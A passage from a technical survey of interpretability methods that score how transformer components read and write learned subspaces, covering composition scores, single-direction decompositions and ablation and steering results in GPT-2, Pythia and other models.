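$$g(r_1^\top h)\,(r_2^\top h)\; w$$

so both $r_1$ and $r_2$ need a read share. Because the two factors multiply, a large share for $r_2$ has no effect on inputs where $g(r_1^\top h)$ is near zero. A subspace that only $r_1$ reads can act as a switch for information that comes from elsewhere in the state. The weights show that both routes exist but not how often either is open.

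### Splitting heads into single directions

A composition score for a whole head can miss a connection that uses only a few dimensions. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) calculated composition scores for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work on indirect object identification had shown to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

Because $C^2$ is a weighted average, a perfect match between two single directions may barely change it. Suppose two heads each spread their gain roughly evenly over 64 directions, and one output direction of the first coincides exactly with one input direction of the second. This match adds only $1/64 \times 1/64$, or 0.02%, to $C^2$, whose chance level is 0.13%. Scoring that one output direction against the whole second head gives 1.6%, twelve times the chance level.

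Merullo and colleagues therefore write a head's matrix as a sum of single-direction terms,

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

and score each term separately. Here $s_i$ is the gain, $v_i$ the input direction and $u_i$ the output direction. For a learned subspace, the quantity to calculate is $\lVert P^\top v_i \rVert^2$, the part of each input direction that lies inside it. The read share is the average of these values weighted by $p_i$, so the split shows whether a modest share comes from one strong match or from many faint overlaps. It also multiplies the number of tests by 64, which makes the correction for multiple testing more important.

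If two gains are equal, their singular vectors aren't unique, because any two perpendicular directions in the plane they span could be chosen instead. The post *formalizing composition* argues that a measure of composition should not depend on that choice. The score for a whole head doesn't depend on it, but scores for separate terms do, so terms with nearly equal gains are better scored as a group.

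In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) take the ten strongest output directions of one head and the ten strongest input directions of another, then find the largest cosine between any two vectors, one from each of the spaces they span. This measures only the best match, so it suits a search for narrow connections, but it also raises the cosine expected by chance. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream have a best cosine of about 0.2, whereas the cosine between two random directions is typically around 0.04.

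Singular vectors also have to be perpendicular, and nothing guarantees that a head's separate functions are. Bushnaq and colleagues instead learn to express each weight matrix as a sum of single-direction terms, possibly more terms than the matrix has dimensions, trained so that the model needs as few as possible on any given input. The terms can then reflect what the model later does with the matrix's output, which singular value decomposition ignores. But the terms also depend on the training run. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched the reading vectors from two runs to their closest counterparts, the average cosine was 0.52, compared with 0.13 before training. A subspace's overlap with one of these terms could therefore change between runs, but its read share for the whole matrix would not.

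### Weighting directions by how much the state varies

The read share counts all directions equally, even those along which the hidden state hardly varies. Suppose a neuron multiplies a coordinate inside the subspace by 2 and a coordinate outside it by 1. Its read share is $4/5$, or 80%. If the inside coordinate has a variance of 0.01 on ordinary text, the outside one has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the subspace accounts for only $0.04/1.04$, or 4%, of the variance in the neuron's input.

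Bushnaq and colleagues make this kind of correction when they compare what different heads read. They multiply each head's matrix by the principal axes of the data, scaled by how much the data vary along each axis. For a subspace, with $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the states, the corresponding share is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\big(R\, PP^\top \Sigma\, PP^\top R^\top\big)}{\operatorname{tr}\big(R\, \Sigma\, R^\top\big)}$$

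A dormant direction can have a large plain share, but its weighted share will be close to zero. The weighted share depends on the text used to estimate $\Sigma$ as well as on the weights. It can exceed 1 if the contributions from inside and outside the subspace partly cancel.

Weighting also changes the chance level. If most of the variation lies along a few directions, unrelated matrices overlap a good deal after weighting, and any subspace that contains one of those directions gets a high share whether or not it carries the concept. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore apply the same weighting to random matrices and use their average overlap as the baseline. For a learned subspace, the baseline could be random subspaces matched for variance, like those Jiang used for ablation.

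A baseline for one score doesn't apply to another either. The similarity measure in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* is a cosine between two matrices, each formed by multiplying a head's matrix by its own transpose. For random heads of the size in that study, its unweighted average is 0.143. Wang's $C^2$ averages 0.0013 in a stream of the same width. The difference comes only from the denominators, so a value of 0.14 would be about average on the first measure but about 100 times the average on the second.

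### The last reader and the indirect routes

After the final layer, only the unembedding reads the hidden state. It has a row for every token in the vocabulary, but most rows are irrelevant to any particular claim. For subject number, the relevant reading vector is the difference between the rows for "goes" and "go", since this determines the log odds between the two verbs. The share of this vector that lies inside the subspace, after folding in the last normalisation, measures how strongly the unembedding reads the subspace when comparing the verbs. A low share for a subspace at the end of the model is evidence against the model using it for this choice, but in an early layer it may only mean that other components transform the information first.

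A component can also use the subspace indirectly. One head may read the subspace and write the result elsewhere in the residual stream, where a second head reads it. For the first head's value channel, the weights along this route multiply to $R_2 W_{OV,1} P$. The number of routes grows quickly with the number of layers, and each step introduces an unknown attention weight and another factor of $1/\sigma(h)$. Direct scores miss these routes, but they can also overstate use. A head in the last layer may have weights that read the subspace strongly even though an earlier component has already removed the information from the stream.

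An alternative is to measure all the routes together with derivatives. Let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of some later quantity with respect to the hidden state at the site, on input $x$. The later quantity could be a head's output or the log odds of the two verbs. A non-linear counterpart of the read share is then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_x \lVert J(x) P \rVert_F^2}{\mathbb{E}_x \lVert J(x) \rVert_F^2}$$

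This measure accounts for attention, gates, normalisation and every intermediate layer at once. If the later quantity depends linearly on the state, the measure equals the ordinary read share.

The derivatives have to be squared before they are averaged. The component discussed above outputs $\lvert c - 4 \rvert$, where $c$ is 2 after singular subjects and 6 after plural ones. Its derivative is $-1$ after singular subjects and $+1$ after plural ones, so the average derivative is zero even though the component responds to $c$ on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues face the same problem when estimating how strongly one part of a model influences another. They multiply each derivative by the activation of the earlier part and sum the results over a dataset, but they also calculate a version based on absolute values, because contributions with opposite signs can cancel.

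Derivatives describe only small changes. A neuron that is switched off has a derivative of zero, although a larger edit might switch it on. Derivatives also miss effects that depend on a large change in attention, like the one at "cherished" in Qwen2.5-0.5B. If a subspace has a high read share in the weights but a low one in the averaged derivatives, the connection exists but is probably inactive on the inputs tested, and a successful edit to that subspace is suspect.

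### Writing and reading the same part

Song and colleagues suggest that early and late layers communicate through a shared subspace, which they call a bridge. High written and read shares are not enough to support such a claim. In a two-dimensional subspace with perpendicular directions $p_1$ and $p_2$, an earlier head might write only along $p_1$ and a later head might read only along $p_2$. Both shares would be 100%, but the later head would read nothing that the earlier head wrote.

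The missing test is the coupling coefficient calculated inside the subspace:

$$C_P^2 = \frac{\lVert R\,PP^\top W \rVert_F^2}{\lVert RP \rVert_F^2\; \lVert P^\top W \rVert_F^2}$$

$C_P^2$ is 0 in this example and would be 1 if both heads used $p_1$. Because the comparison is now within $k$ dimensions, the chance level is $1/k$, which is 25% for a four-dimensional subspace. $C_P^2$ is therefore much less informative than the shares when $k$ is small. For a single direction it provides no information, because there is only one part to write or read and its value is always 1.

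A second comparison works for any $k$. The full connection between a writer and a reader is the sum of what passes through the subspace and what passes outside it:

$$RW = R\,PP^\top W + R\,(I - PP^\top)\,W$$

If the first term is large but $RW$ is close to zero, the two terms cancel, and the reader receives almost nothing from that writer on an unedited run. Swapping only the subspace would disrupt this cancellation. The illusory direction $v$ in the three-unit network would fail this test if separate components wrote units 1 and 3, since the writer of unit 1 would have a connection of 1 through $v$ but a total connection of 0. Each writer needs a separate comparison because another component's contribution can hide the cancellation.

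## What weight-based studies have found, and how well they predict behaviour

If two components are strongly connected in the weights, we can predict that one affects the other. The simplest test is to remove the connection and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Merullo and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification. They call the four heads that write the name-position signal "inhibition heads" because the signal stops a later name mover head, 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), from copying the repeated name.

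### Single directions between known heads

Scores for whole heads were unreliable, but splitting each inhibition head into its 64 single-direction terms gave a much clearer result. Term 8.6.2, from head 6 in layer 8, scored five standard deviations above the average for its head when matched with the queries of head 9.9. If the scores were normally distributed, the highest of 64 would typically be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant term each. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, fed the inhibition heads mainly through two of its terms.

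To test these predictions, Merullo and colleagues set the gain of one term to zero in the weights and measured the inhibition score:

$$\text{inhibition} = a_{9.9}(\text{right name}) - a_{9.9}(\text{first mention of the repeated name})$$

Here $a_{9.9}$ is the attention that head 9.9 gives to a token. The score is about 0.7 in the intact model. Removing the best-matched term from a single head lowered the score by 7 to 14%, except in head 7.3, where the removal alone had little effect.

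A second experiment kept one term in each inhibition head and removed the other 63. The score was still 0.3 when the best-matched terms were kept, but it fell to 0.04 when the terms with the largest gain were kept. For this task, how strongly a head writes in a direction was a poor guide to what the direction does, and the match with the later head was a much better guide. A large written share for a learned subspace calls for the same caution until we know which later components read that part of it.

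The best-matched terms also worked well for controlling the model. Replacing a head's output with a multiple of one term's output direction made head 9.9 avoid either the first name or the second, depending on the multiple. The direction therefore encodes a name's position, as the DAS direction $v_{\text{resid}}$ does.

Merullo and colleagues patched the inhibition directions between matched sentences, which reduced the logit difference by 97.5% and changed 35% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues had replaced the entire residual state and got 123.6% and 54.8%. The two teams used different test sentences, so the comparison is rough, but directions taken from the weights apparently come close to the whole state's effect without exceeding it. A high patching score is not by itself evidence against an illusory subspace, although Merullo and colleagues present theirs as such. Better evidence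 is that a head known to matter writes along these directions, and that removing its contribution weakens the behaviour.

They also tried a task in which the prompt lists several objects, then lists all but one of them in a new order, and the model has to name the missing one. With three objects, GPT-2 small was right 64% of the time. Setting the outputs of three inhibition terms according to the position of the right answer raised this to 86%. With eight objects, the same edit brought accuracy to about 51%, roughly the unedited model's accuracy with four. Because the experimenters supplied the answer's position, the gain shows that later heads can use these directions to select an item, but not how well the model sets them on its own.

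### A connection that failed, and one that the task did not need

The method did not work for keys. Head 4.11 attends to the previous token, and induction heads use what it writes to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. When Merullo and colleagues scored the terms of 4.11 against the keys of induction head 5.5, no single term stood out.

Wang later scored whole heads, comparing each pair only with others of the same type and separation, and found that head 4.11 ranked first among the heads writing to the keys of each of the five induction heads in GPT-2 small. The two results are compatible if the connection is spread over many directions. Identifying a token among tens of thousands probably takes many dimensions, whereas choosing between two names takes one. A negative result from either method is weak evidence against a connection, because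 whole-head scores tend to miss connections that use few directions and single-term scores tend to miss those spread over many.

The search for single terms also turned up a possible false positive. Among the heads they had not already linked to head 9.9, Merullo and colleagues found the strongest match in term 8.3.0, but removing that term changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. The connection exists, but judging by indirect object identification alone, it has almost no effect.

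It may do something else. Head 8.3 attends to plausible continuations of the text. After "I see the pork. I am eating", it attended strongly to "pork", but much less strongly when the last word was "drinking". This pattern held over 84 pairs of verbs and nouns. Adding a large multiple of the term's output direction to the residual stream changed the attention of head 9.9 slightly on average, but the effect was inconsistent across texts. So this is a false positive for one task, but it remains unsettled for the model as a whole. A claim that the model uses a subspace for a particular concept concerns a specific task, which a weight score does not identify.

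### Most pairs of heads are far from chance

Wang extended the scoring from known circuits to every eligible pair of components in seven models, the largest being Pythia-6.9B. Averaged over the query, key and value channels, 70% to 89% of head pairs, depending on the model, were at least two standard deviations from chance. In models with random weights, only about 5% were.

Many of these pairs score below chance, meaning that the later head reads directions in which the earlier one hardly writes. In GPT-2 small, 34% of pairs in the key channel and 65% in the value channel were below chance. The checkpoints of Pythia-160m suggest that models learn this separation late in training. After 1,000 training steps, 61% of its key-channel pairs were already above chance and none was below, but by the end of training 27% were below. A read share well under $k/d$ may therefore reflect learned separation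 as well as simple lack of contact, particularly in the value channel.

The weights connecting two neurons give some evidence about how the neurons behave. GPT-2 small has 2,066 pairs in which the earlier neuron's writing vector and the later one's reading vector have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5, a level random vectors would essentially never reach. On ordinary text, the activations of these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs, so the connections are generally not dormant. The correlation doesn't establish that the earlier neuron drives the later one, because a third component could drive both.

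### Removing a community of heads

From the strongest connections between heads in GPT-2 small, Wang built a network and divided it into five communities. One of them, with 30 heads, contained all five induction heads. To measure what it contributes, he used prompts consisting of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The induction gain is

$$G = \text{average loss on the first block} - \text{average loss on the copy}$$

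Random tokens are unpredictable the first time they appear, so a positive gain has to come from copying. In the intact model, the loss fell from 12.61 nats to 0.21 (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages destroyed 94.7% of the gain. For random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, the median was 1.9%. The parts of the community are as informative as the whole:

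| Heads removed | Number | Gain destroyed | Median for matched random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| All the others | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Head 4.11 and the others | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Head 4.11 has the strongest key connection into every induction head, yet removing it alone did very little. Removing the other 24 heads caused 13.5% damage, and removing head 4.11 as well raised this to 72.9%. Other heads in the community can evidently compensate when only head 4.11 is removed, so an experimenter who tested one head at a time would have dismissed a correct prediction from the weights.

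The result is less clear in some of the other five models. In GPT-2 medium, removing the community destroyed 93.4% of the gain, while removing controls destroyed 2.0%. But in GPT-Neo, removing random sets of heads matched by layer destroyed 97.1%, almost as much as removing the community. In Pythia-2.8B, the community included 443 of the 1,024 heads, which left too few to build a separate control with the same number in each layer. A control of equal size drawn from the remaining heads destroyed only 2.9%. Wang also removed only the community whose function he already knew, so whether the other four correspond to functions remains untested.

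Ranking neurons tests more directly whether the scores predict importance. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how well their writing vectors match what the five induction heads read. Ablating the top 1,000 neurons (2.7% of the total) removed 19.5% of the gain, compared with a median of 0.1% for matched random sets. Ablating the top 100 removed only 0.6%. The ranking therefore identified a population of neurons that matters for copying, but no small group that copying depends on.

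### A subspace that many heads share

Scoring pairs shows which components could communicate. To find directions that many of them share, Wang added up the read and written shares of a single direction $v$ over every matrix $X$ through which a head reads or writes, together with the embedding and unembedding. With each $X$ arranged so that its columns lie in the residual stream, the total is

$$\sum_X \frac{\lVert X^\top v\rVert^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2} = v^\top S v, \qquad S = \sum_X \frac{X X^\top}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2}$$

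The top eigenvectors of $S$ are the directions with the largest total of read and written shares. Wang's procedure keeps the two of the first ten that carry the most information about position compared with token identity, because induction depends on where tokens occur.

For the three GPT-2 models, the subspace can be chosen from the weights alone, because they include a learned vector for each position. The Pythia models have no such vectors, so Wang estimated the positional signal by averaging middle-layer states over 32 sequences of random tokens. The choice of subspace therefore depends partly on activations for half of the six models.

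He then removed the two directions from the residual stream before every layer and before the unembedding. The table compares this with removing the two directions along which middle-layer states vary most (activation PCA). "Text loss" is the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

| Model | Wang's subspace: gain destroyed | Text loss | Activation PCA: gain destroyed | Text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
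| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | +1.6 | 87.4% | +7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | +3.4 | 88.5% | +7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | +1.3 | 86.6% | +3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | +8.1 | 42.0% | +3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | +9.7 | 78.0% | +7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | +8.6 | 84.5% | +8.2 |

Random pairs of directions destroyed at most 3.0% of the gain in these models. (GPT-Neo is left out because random pairs destroyed 60 to 98% of its gain.) But the 82 to 96% range covers two very different outcomes. In GPT-2 small, the loss on the first block barely moved, from 12.56 to 12.84, while the loss on the copy rose from 0.25 to 11.89. The model lost its ability to copy but kept most of its other abilities. In Pythia-6.9B, the loss rose to 16.78 on the first block and 15.47 on the copy. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, so after the deletion this model did worse than a uniform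 guess on both blocks, and almost any other ability would have disappeared along with induction.

Some of this damage could come from setting the subspace's coordinates to zero, whereas Wang used averages when ablating heads. Directions that many components share could well have a large average value, and an ablation that kept this value would show how much of the damage comes from removing information. For now, GPT-2 small and large provide the best evidence that the pooled scores find a subspace with a specific role, while the Pythia results mainly show that the models can't function without it.

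### Predicting where steering works

The unembedding reads the final hidden state directly, so it allows a simpler prediction: a direction that the unembedding can read should be good for steering. Billa tested this prediction. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the hidden state at each layer, a technique known as the logit lens, and counts how often the right token comes out on top:

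$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \text{share of prompts for which } \arg\max\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\big) \text{ is the right token}$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The steering vector is the mean hidden state over prompts with the target answer minus the mean over the other prompts. Its success is how much adding it raises the target's probability.

Across 24 concepts with two possible answers, each concept's highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its best steering effect in the five models tested. Many concepts with an $A_{\text{lin}}$ near zero hardly steer at all, which raises the correlation. Among concepts with an $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1, the correlation was still at least 0.84 in three models but only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B.

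This measure uses the model's activations as well as its weights. Projecting the steering vector itself through the unembedding is closer to a read share. The target token's score under this projection correlated with the effect of steering at 0.73 to 0.84 in three models. By contrast, ordinary probes in Gemma-2-2B classified the concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, even though steering in the early layers had no effect. Whether a later component can read a direction was a far better predictor of whether an edit would work than whether a probe can read it.

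Some of Billa's failures have simple explanations. A vector for whether a number is odd or even had little effect, although $A_{\text{lin}}$ was 0.27, because the vector's projection ranked the target token 13,440th. This is a mismatch between the state and the direction, which a score for the direction itself would catch. A gender vector pointed at the right word, "she", but that word already had a probability of about 0.4, which barely rose. The prediction about reading was correct, but the chosen measure of behaviour couldn't confirm it.

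All these results concern usability. For a LoReFT subspace, a good match with the unembedding would predict that the edit works, but it wouldn't show whether the model ordinarily uses that subspace.

### Early layers and indirect reading

Billa found that $A_{\text{lin}}$ was zero in the first 15 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers for all five of the larger concept families examined. The information could still have been present and in use at those layers. For sequences such as the days of the week, a small network trained to correct the hidden state before the unembedding recovered the next item with 91% accuracy at layer 5. However, such a network can compute part of the answer itself, as non-linear alignment maps can. On geography, it reached 100% accuracy, compared with 60% for the model itself.

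A refusal direction could steer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from its middle layer, but entity and fact vectors had no effect at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. A middle-layer subspace may act through later heads and MLPs before it affects any particular token, so poor readability through the unembedding is weak evidence that the subspace is unused.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured how much of the direction a component writes survives to the unembedding. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, about a tenth survived when the component wrote before the second layer. Up to eight tenths survived when it wrote in the last third of the model, except in the final layer, where less did. Comparing an early subspace with the unembedding therefore means using directions that will have mostly changed by the time they reach it.

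The same mistake can hide connections between middle layers. Oskin described what one component wrote in terms of the unembedding, and what the next component read in terms of its own layer, and found a correlation of −0.02 between the two. When he described both in terms of the reading component's layer, the correlation rose to 0.28, which is modest but enough to show that the near-zero result was a false negative. This required running the model, because he had to put different tokens at the same position in many texts and average the states that reached that layer.

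Weights also don't show when a component is active. According to Oskin, an MLP neuron's contribution to predictions depends about equally on its writing vector and on the inputs that activate it, and the vector alone narrows the tokens the neuron promotes to only a seventh of the vocabulary. Contributions can also cancel each other. Across eighteen models, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. Composition scores lose the signs because they square every entry, so a reader may have strong connections to several writers but receive almost nothing from them in total.

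### Functions spread over several heads

Read shares for individual heads also depend on the assumption that heads are the right units. Bushnaq and colleagues avoided this assumption by training single-direction terms for their four-layer model. During training, they removed terms that seemed unnecessary for a given input, and chose some of the removals to do as much damage as possible. This makes it harder for a term to look unnecessary only because another compensates for it.

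In the attention layers, the resulting terms typically spanned several heads. One query-side term responded to some forms of the verb "to be" and interacted with two key-side terms. With one of these, it detected the word "it" together with such a verb. The heads that attend to the previous token used non-overlapping subspaces for the information they carried over.

If several heads share one function, each head's read share for a learned subspace may be unremarkable, and correcting for hundreds of separate tests could leave none of them significant. Scoring the term they share would reveal the connection. If several heads do the same thing in different subspaces, finding that one does not read from the learned subspace is no evidence that the others don't. Because the terms vary between training runs, it is too early to replace head scores with term scores, but it would be reasonable to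 compute both.

The method also deals more directly than a composition score can with connections that the weights permit but the model does not use. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weights have no effect on an input if they read only directions in which that input's activations are zero. Their training estimates which terms the model needs for each input. This requires running the model many times, so the result is evidence about particular runs rather than a calculation from the weights alone.

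### Applying the scores to a trained subspace

The directions in these studies mostly come from the weights or from differences between average states. DAS and LoReFT choose theirs by their effect on the output, so those directions are almost certain to have some connection to later components. A read share above that of a random subspace would therefore be a poor test. There is a small precedent for a better test in GPT-2 small, where 91% of the length of $v_{\text{resid}}$ lay in the dimensions that three known name movers read, against about 50% for a random direction. The heads known to write the position signal also wrote along $v_{\text{resid}}$. But this was one direction on a task whose circuit was already known.

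A convincing general study would have to predict something that the training objective did not already ensure. It could train many subspaces at the same sites, half on real concepts and half on control tasks, and calculate their read and written shares before any further experiments. A difference in written shares between the two groups would be more interesting than one in read shares, because training on the output favours directions that later components read much more strongly than directions that earlier components write to.

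The study would then have to check individual readers. During a swap, the experimenter can let the new value reach every later component except one and measure how much of the effect disappears. Components with high read shares should account for most of the loss, including on tasks whose circuits nobody has traced. The study could estimate the false-positive rate by planting pathways that ordinary prompts leave inactive and counting how often they score high. Subspaces that pass swap and ablation tests but have low direct shares would count as false negatives, and averaged derivatives could reveal whether the missing connection runs through an intermediate component.

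For LoReFT, the study could use the weights to predict the result of swapping the model's own values through $R$. If $R$ had a high read share and a written share no higher than a random subspace's, the prediction would be that the trained edit works and the swap does almost nothing. That prediction would be wrong if the swap worked as well as copying the whole state.

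## Observing ordinary forward passes: when the subspace is written and what its values track

The weights show which components could write to a subspace, but the experimenter has to run the model to see whether they do. In the observational tests, the experimenter runs the model on ordinary text without intervening, records the coordinates $P^\top h$ at each token, and measures how much they vary, where the variation comes from and what it correlates with. For a LoReFT subspace, the experimenter switches the edit off and records $Rh$.

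### How much the coordinates vary

With $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the sample, the subspace's share of the variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(P^\top \Sigma P)}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$$

Averaged over random subspaces, this share is exactly $k/d$. The first $k$ principal directions, along which the states vary most, have the largest possible share. A trained subspace's share normally falls between these two values. A share far below $k/d$ suggests that the subspace is dormant, as with the read part of the MLP direction in GPT-2 small.

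The random baseline can mislead when a few directions dominate the variance, as they do in many language models. Suppose $d = 768$ and one direction holds half of the total variance. If we scale the variances to average 1, the dominant direction has a variance of 384 and the others have about 0.5 each. A direction for subject number that is perpendicular to the dominant one then has about half the variance of the average random direction, but it is no more dormant than the other perpendicular directions. Repeating the comparison after projecting out the first few principal directions helps correct for this.

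The measured variation also depends on which tokens are included. Subject number, for example, is relevant at only a few tokens in a sentence, so averaging over every token dilutes the variation. The model may still use a subspace that holds only a small share of the variation, because later weights can amplify a small signal.

High variance alone is a weak filter. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) selected parts of Mamba's state that varied strongly over a large body of text, then removed them to see whether next-word predictions got worse. They ended up with 668 of 768 candidates, including some whose removal changed accuracy by no more than 2%.

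### Which components supply the variation

The hidden state is an exact sum of what the components have added, so its coordinate along a direction $p$ is an exact sum as well. Write $z = p^\top h$ for the coordinate and $z_c = p^\top \Delta_c$ for the part that component $c$ adds. Each component's share of the variation is

$$s_c = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z_c, z)}{\operatorname{Var}(z)}$$

The shares add up to 1 when the embeddings are counted as components. For a larger subspace, a component's share is the sum of its covariances over the coordinates, divided by the sum of the variances. A share can be negative if a component tends to undo what the others write.

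To find which components write the *concept*, we need a second sum, made up of the differences between each component's average contribution after plural subjects and after singular ones. In the following example, $s$ is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, $t$ is 1 for the past tense and −1 for the present, and all four combinations are equally common.

| Component | What it adds to $z$ | Share of variation | Plural minus singular |
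|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | $2s$ | 20% | 4 |
| MLP B | $3t$ | 90% | 0 |
| Head C | $-s$ | −10% | −2 |
| Head D | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | $5 + s + 3t$ | 100% | 2 |

MLP B supplies nearly all the variation but no information about number. Head A writes the number, and head C removes half of it. Head D makes a large contribution to every state, but that contribution carries no information for later components. Makelov and colleagues made the kind of comparison shown in the last column when they checked which heads wrote different amounts to $v_{\text{resid}}$ for the two name orders. The written shares computed from the weights cannot show these differences.

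One can split a head's contribution further, by the token it came from. At position $i$, the head adds

$$z_c(i) = \sum_j a_{ij}\; p^\top W_{OV}\, \mathrm{LN}(h_j)$$

where $a_{ij}$ is its attention to position $j$ (leaving out constant terms). This traces the value back by one step, which may not reach the original source. Lasri and colleagues found that information about number moves from the noun to its verb between BERT's third and eighth layers, and that most of it travels through other tokens. An attribution at the verb would therefore point mainly to those other tokens, and the experimenter would have to repeat the calculation there. (BERT also normalises the sum itself after each addition, so its earlier terms need rescaling before they add up.)

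The split treats the attention weights as fixed, so if a head adds "plural" only because an earlier component made it attend to "keys", it still attributes the whole contribution to the head.

### The concept, the answer or a correlate

Even if a probe can recover the subject's number from a subspace's coordinates, the coordinates might track something else that usually matches it, such as the verb form the model is about to produce or the number of the nearest noun. If the nearest noun has the same number as the subject in 95% of sentences, a subspace that stores only the nearest noun's number will let a probe recover the subject's number 95% of the time.

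We can distinguish between candidates for what the subspace tracks only by using sentences where they predict different values. For example, we can take sentences that begin like "The boy that holds the keys", where the subject is singular but the noun nearest the main verb is plural, and divide them by whether the model gets that verb right.

| What the value tracks | Value when the model prefers "goes" | Value when it prefers "go" |
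|---|---|---|
| The subject's number | singular | singular |
| The model's choice of verb | singular | plural |
| The nearest noun's number | plural | plural |

Real subspaces will rarely match one row exactly, so a graded measure is useful. Lasri and colleagues use $\mathcal{V}$-information, which is the reduction in uncertainty that a given family of probes can achieve. They apply it to whole hidden states, but it works equally well for the coordinates in a subspace:

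$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(P^\top h \to N) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(N) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(N \mid P^\top h)$$

Here $N$ is the label, and each $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach, first without seeing the coordinates and then with them. If singular and plural are equally common, the first term is 1 bit. If the best probe that sees the coordinates has an average loss of 0.1 bits, the coordinates provide 0.9 bits of information about the label. One can compute this for the grammatical number of the subject, the model's verb and the nearest noun on the same sentences and compare the results.

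### Reading a direction from 100,000 passages

An experimenter without a list of candidates can use unrelated text to find some, as Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) did in *Causal Drawbridges*. They studied a restriction on English questions. "I know what she looked down and saw" is fine, but "I know what she baked cookies and won" sounds wrong, although both sentences leave out the object of the second verb. Linguists call the second kind an island. Acceptability varies by degrees, and people rated these two phrases 6.29 and 2.16 on average on a seven-point scale.

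Boguraev and Mahowald measured how much replacing "that" with "what" raises the probability a model gives to a missing object. In 25 models, this score correlated with the human ratings at between 0.54 and 0.80. They then used DAS to train single directions in three small models, using eight phrases that both people and models accept and eight that both reject. Each swap replaced the value along the direction in an unacceptable sentence with the value from an acceptable one.

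The first observational test used the unedited models. Boguraev and Mahowald projected sentences with all 33 of their phrases onto the learned directions and found that a phrase's average position correlated strongly with the model's score for it. They regard this as evidence of faithfulness, since a direction that explains the behaviour ought to put borderline phrases in the middle. That is a stricter requirement than a successful swap. But the 33 phrases include the ones used for training, which came from the two ends of the scale and so raise the correlation by themselves. The correlation among the unseen, borderline phrases would be better evidence.

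For the second test, they cut Project Gutenberg books into eight-token passages, drew 100,000 at random and ran GPT-2 on them. They projected the state after layer 6, at the position where "and" stood in the training sentences, onto each of the five trained directions. DAS doesn't determine a direction's sign, so they flipped signs where needed to make the five agree. They then standardised the values, averaged them across the directions and read the 75 passages with the highest averages and the 75 with the lowest.

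Many passages at both ends had "and" at that position. At the acceptable end it tended to connect actions, as in "crept up and stolen" and "look up and see", while at the other end it listed things, as in "meat and bread" and "books and papers". Other tokens in that position were often "to", "for" or "just" at the acceptable end, and "or", "nor" or a comma at the other. Boguraev and Mahowald propose that the model represents "and" differently when it expresses a relation, such as sequence or purpose, than when it merely joins two items. This resembles an old suggestion by the linguist John Ross, who derived "went to the store and bought" from "went to the store to buy".

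They call the analysis "qualitative and noisy", and warn that they can't observe which features the direction responds to or rule out surface correlates such as whether the first verb takes an object. The lists support this. The acceptable end includes several fragments of copyright registrations, and many passages there contain pairs such as "back and forth" and "up and down", which connect directions rather than actions. A classifier given only standard word vectors for the first verb phrase could also separate all 16 training phrases, so the two groups differ in much more than acceptability.

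An even simpler correlate, whether the word before "and" is a particle or a noun, fits most of their examples. In six of the eight acceptable training phrases, that word is a particle such as "up", "down" or "back". In all eight unacceptable ones, it is a noun. GPT-2 processes "and" before the second verb, so whatever the direction encodes there must come from the earlier words. "Crept up and" has a particle before "and", while "meat and" has a noun. The passages without "and" often show the same pattern, with "riding up to him" and "reached down to catch" at one end and "wife nor child" and "a stool or two" at the other. Phrases like "drove to the market and bought", where a noun comes before "and" but people accept the question, could separate the two explanations, but the training set had only one.

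Reading the extremes is therefore useful for coming up with hypotheses, but it doesn't test them well. The two lists cover 0.15% of the passages, and a reader who expects a linguistic distinction will probably find one. A fairer test would be to write down the hypothesis, use it to predict the values of new passages from the whole range, and compare it with the simpler alternatives.

### A "truth" subspace that tracks the answer

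*Causal Drawbridges* leaves several interpretations open, but *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (ICML 2026) reports observational evidence clearly against the intended interpretation of the subspace it studied. In three instruction-tuned models verifying arithmetic, DAS found a subspace that seemed to encode whether the arithmetic was true, and swapping values in it could steer wrong answers towards right ones. But on held-out samples, a probe trained to read the truth from the subspace performed at chance, while a probe trained to read the model's own prediction was always right.

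The swaps could work even if the subspace holds the answer the model is about to give rather than whether the equation is true. Suppose the model wrongly accepts 17 + 25 = 43. Copying in the value from an equation it rejects would then make it correctly reject this one too. On problems the model solves, its answer matches the truth, so the training labels fit both possibilities.

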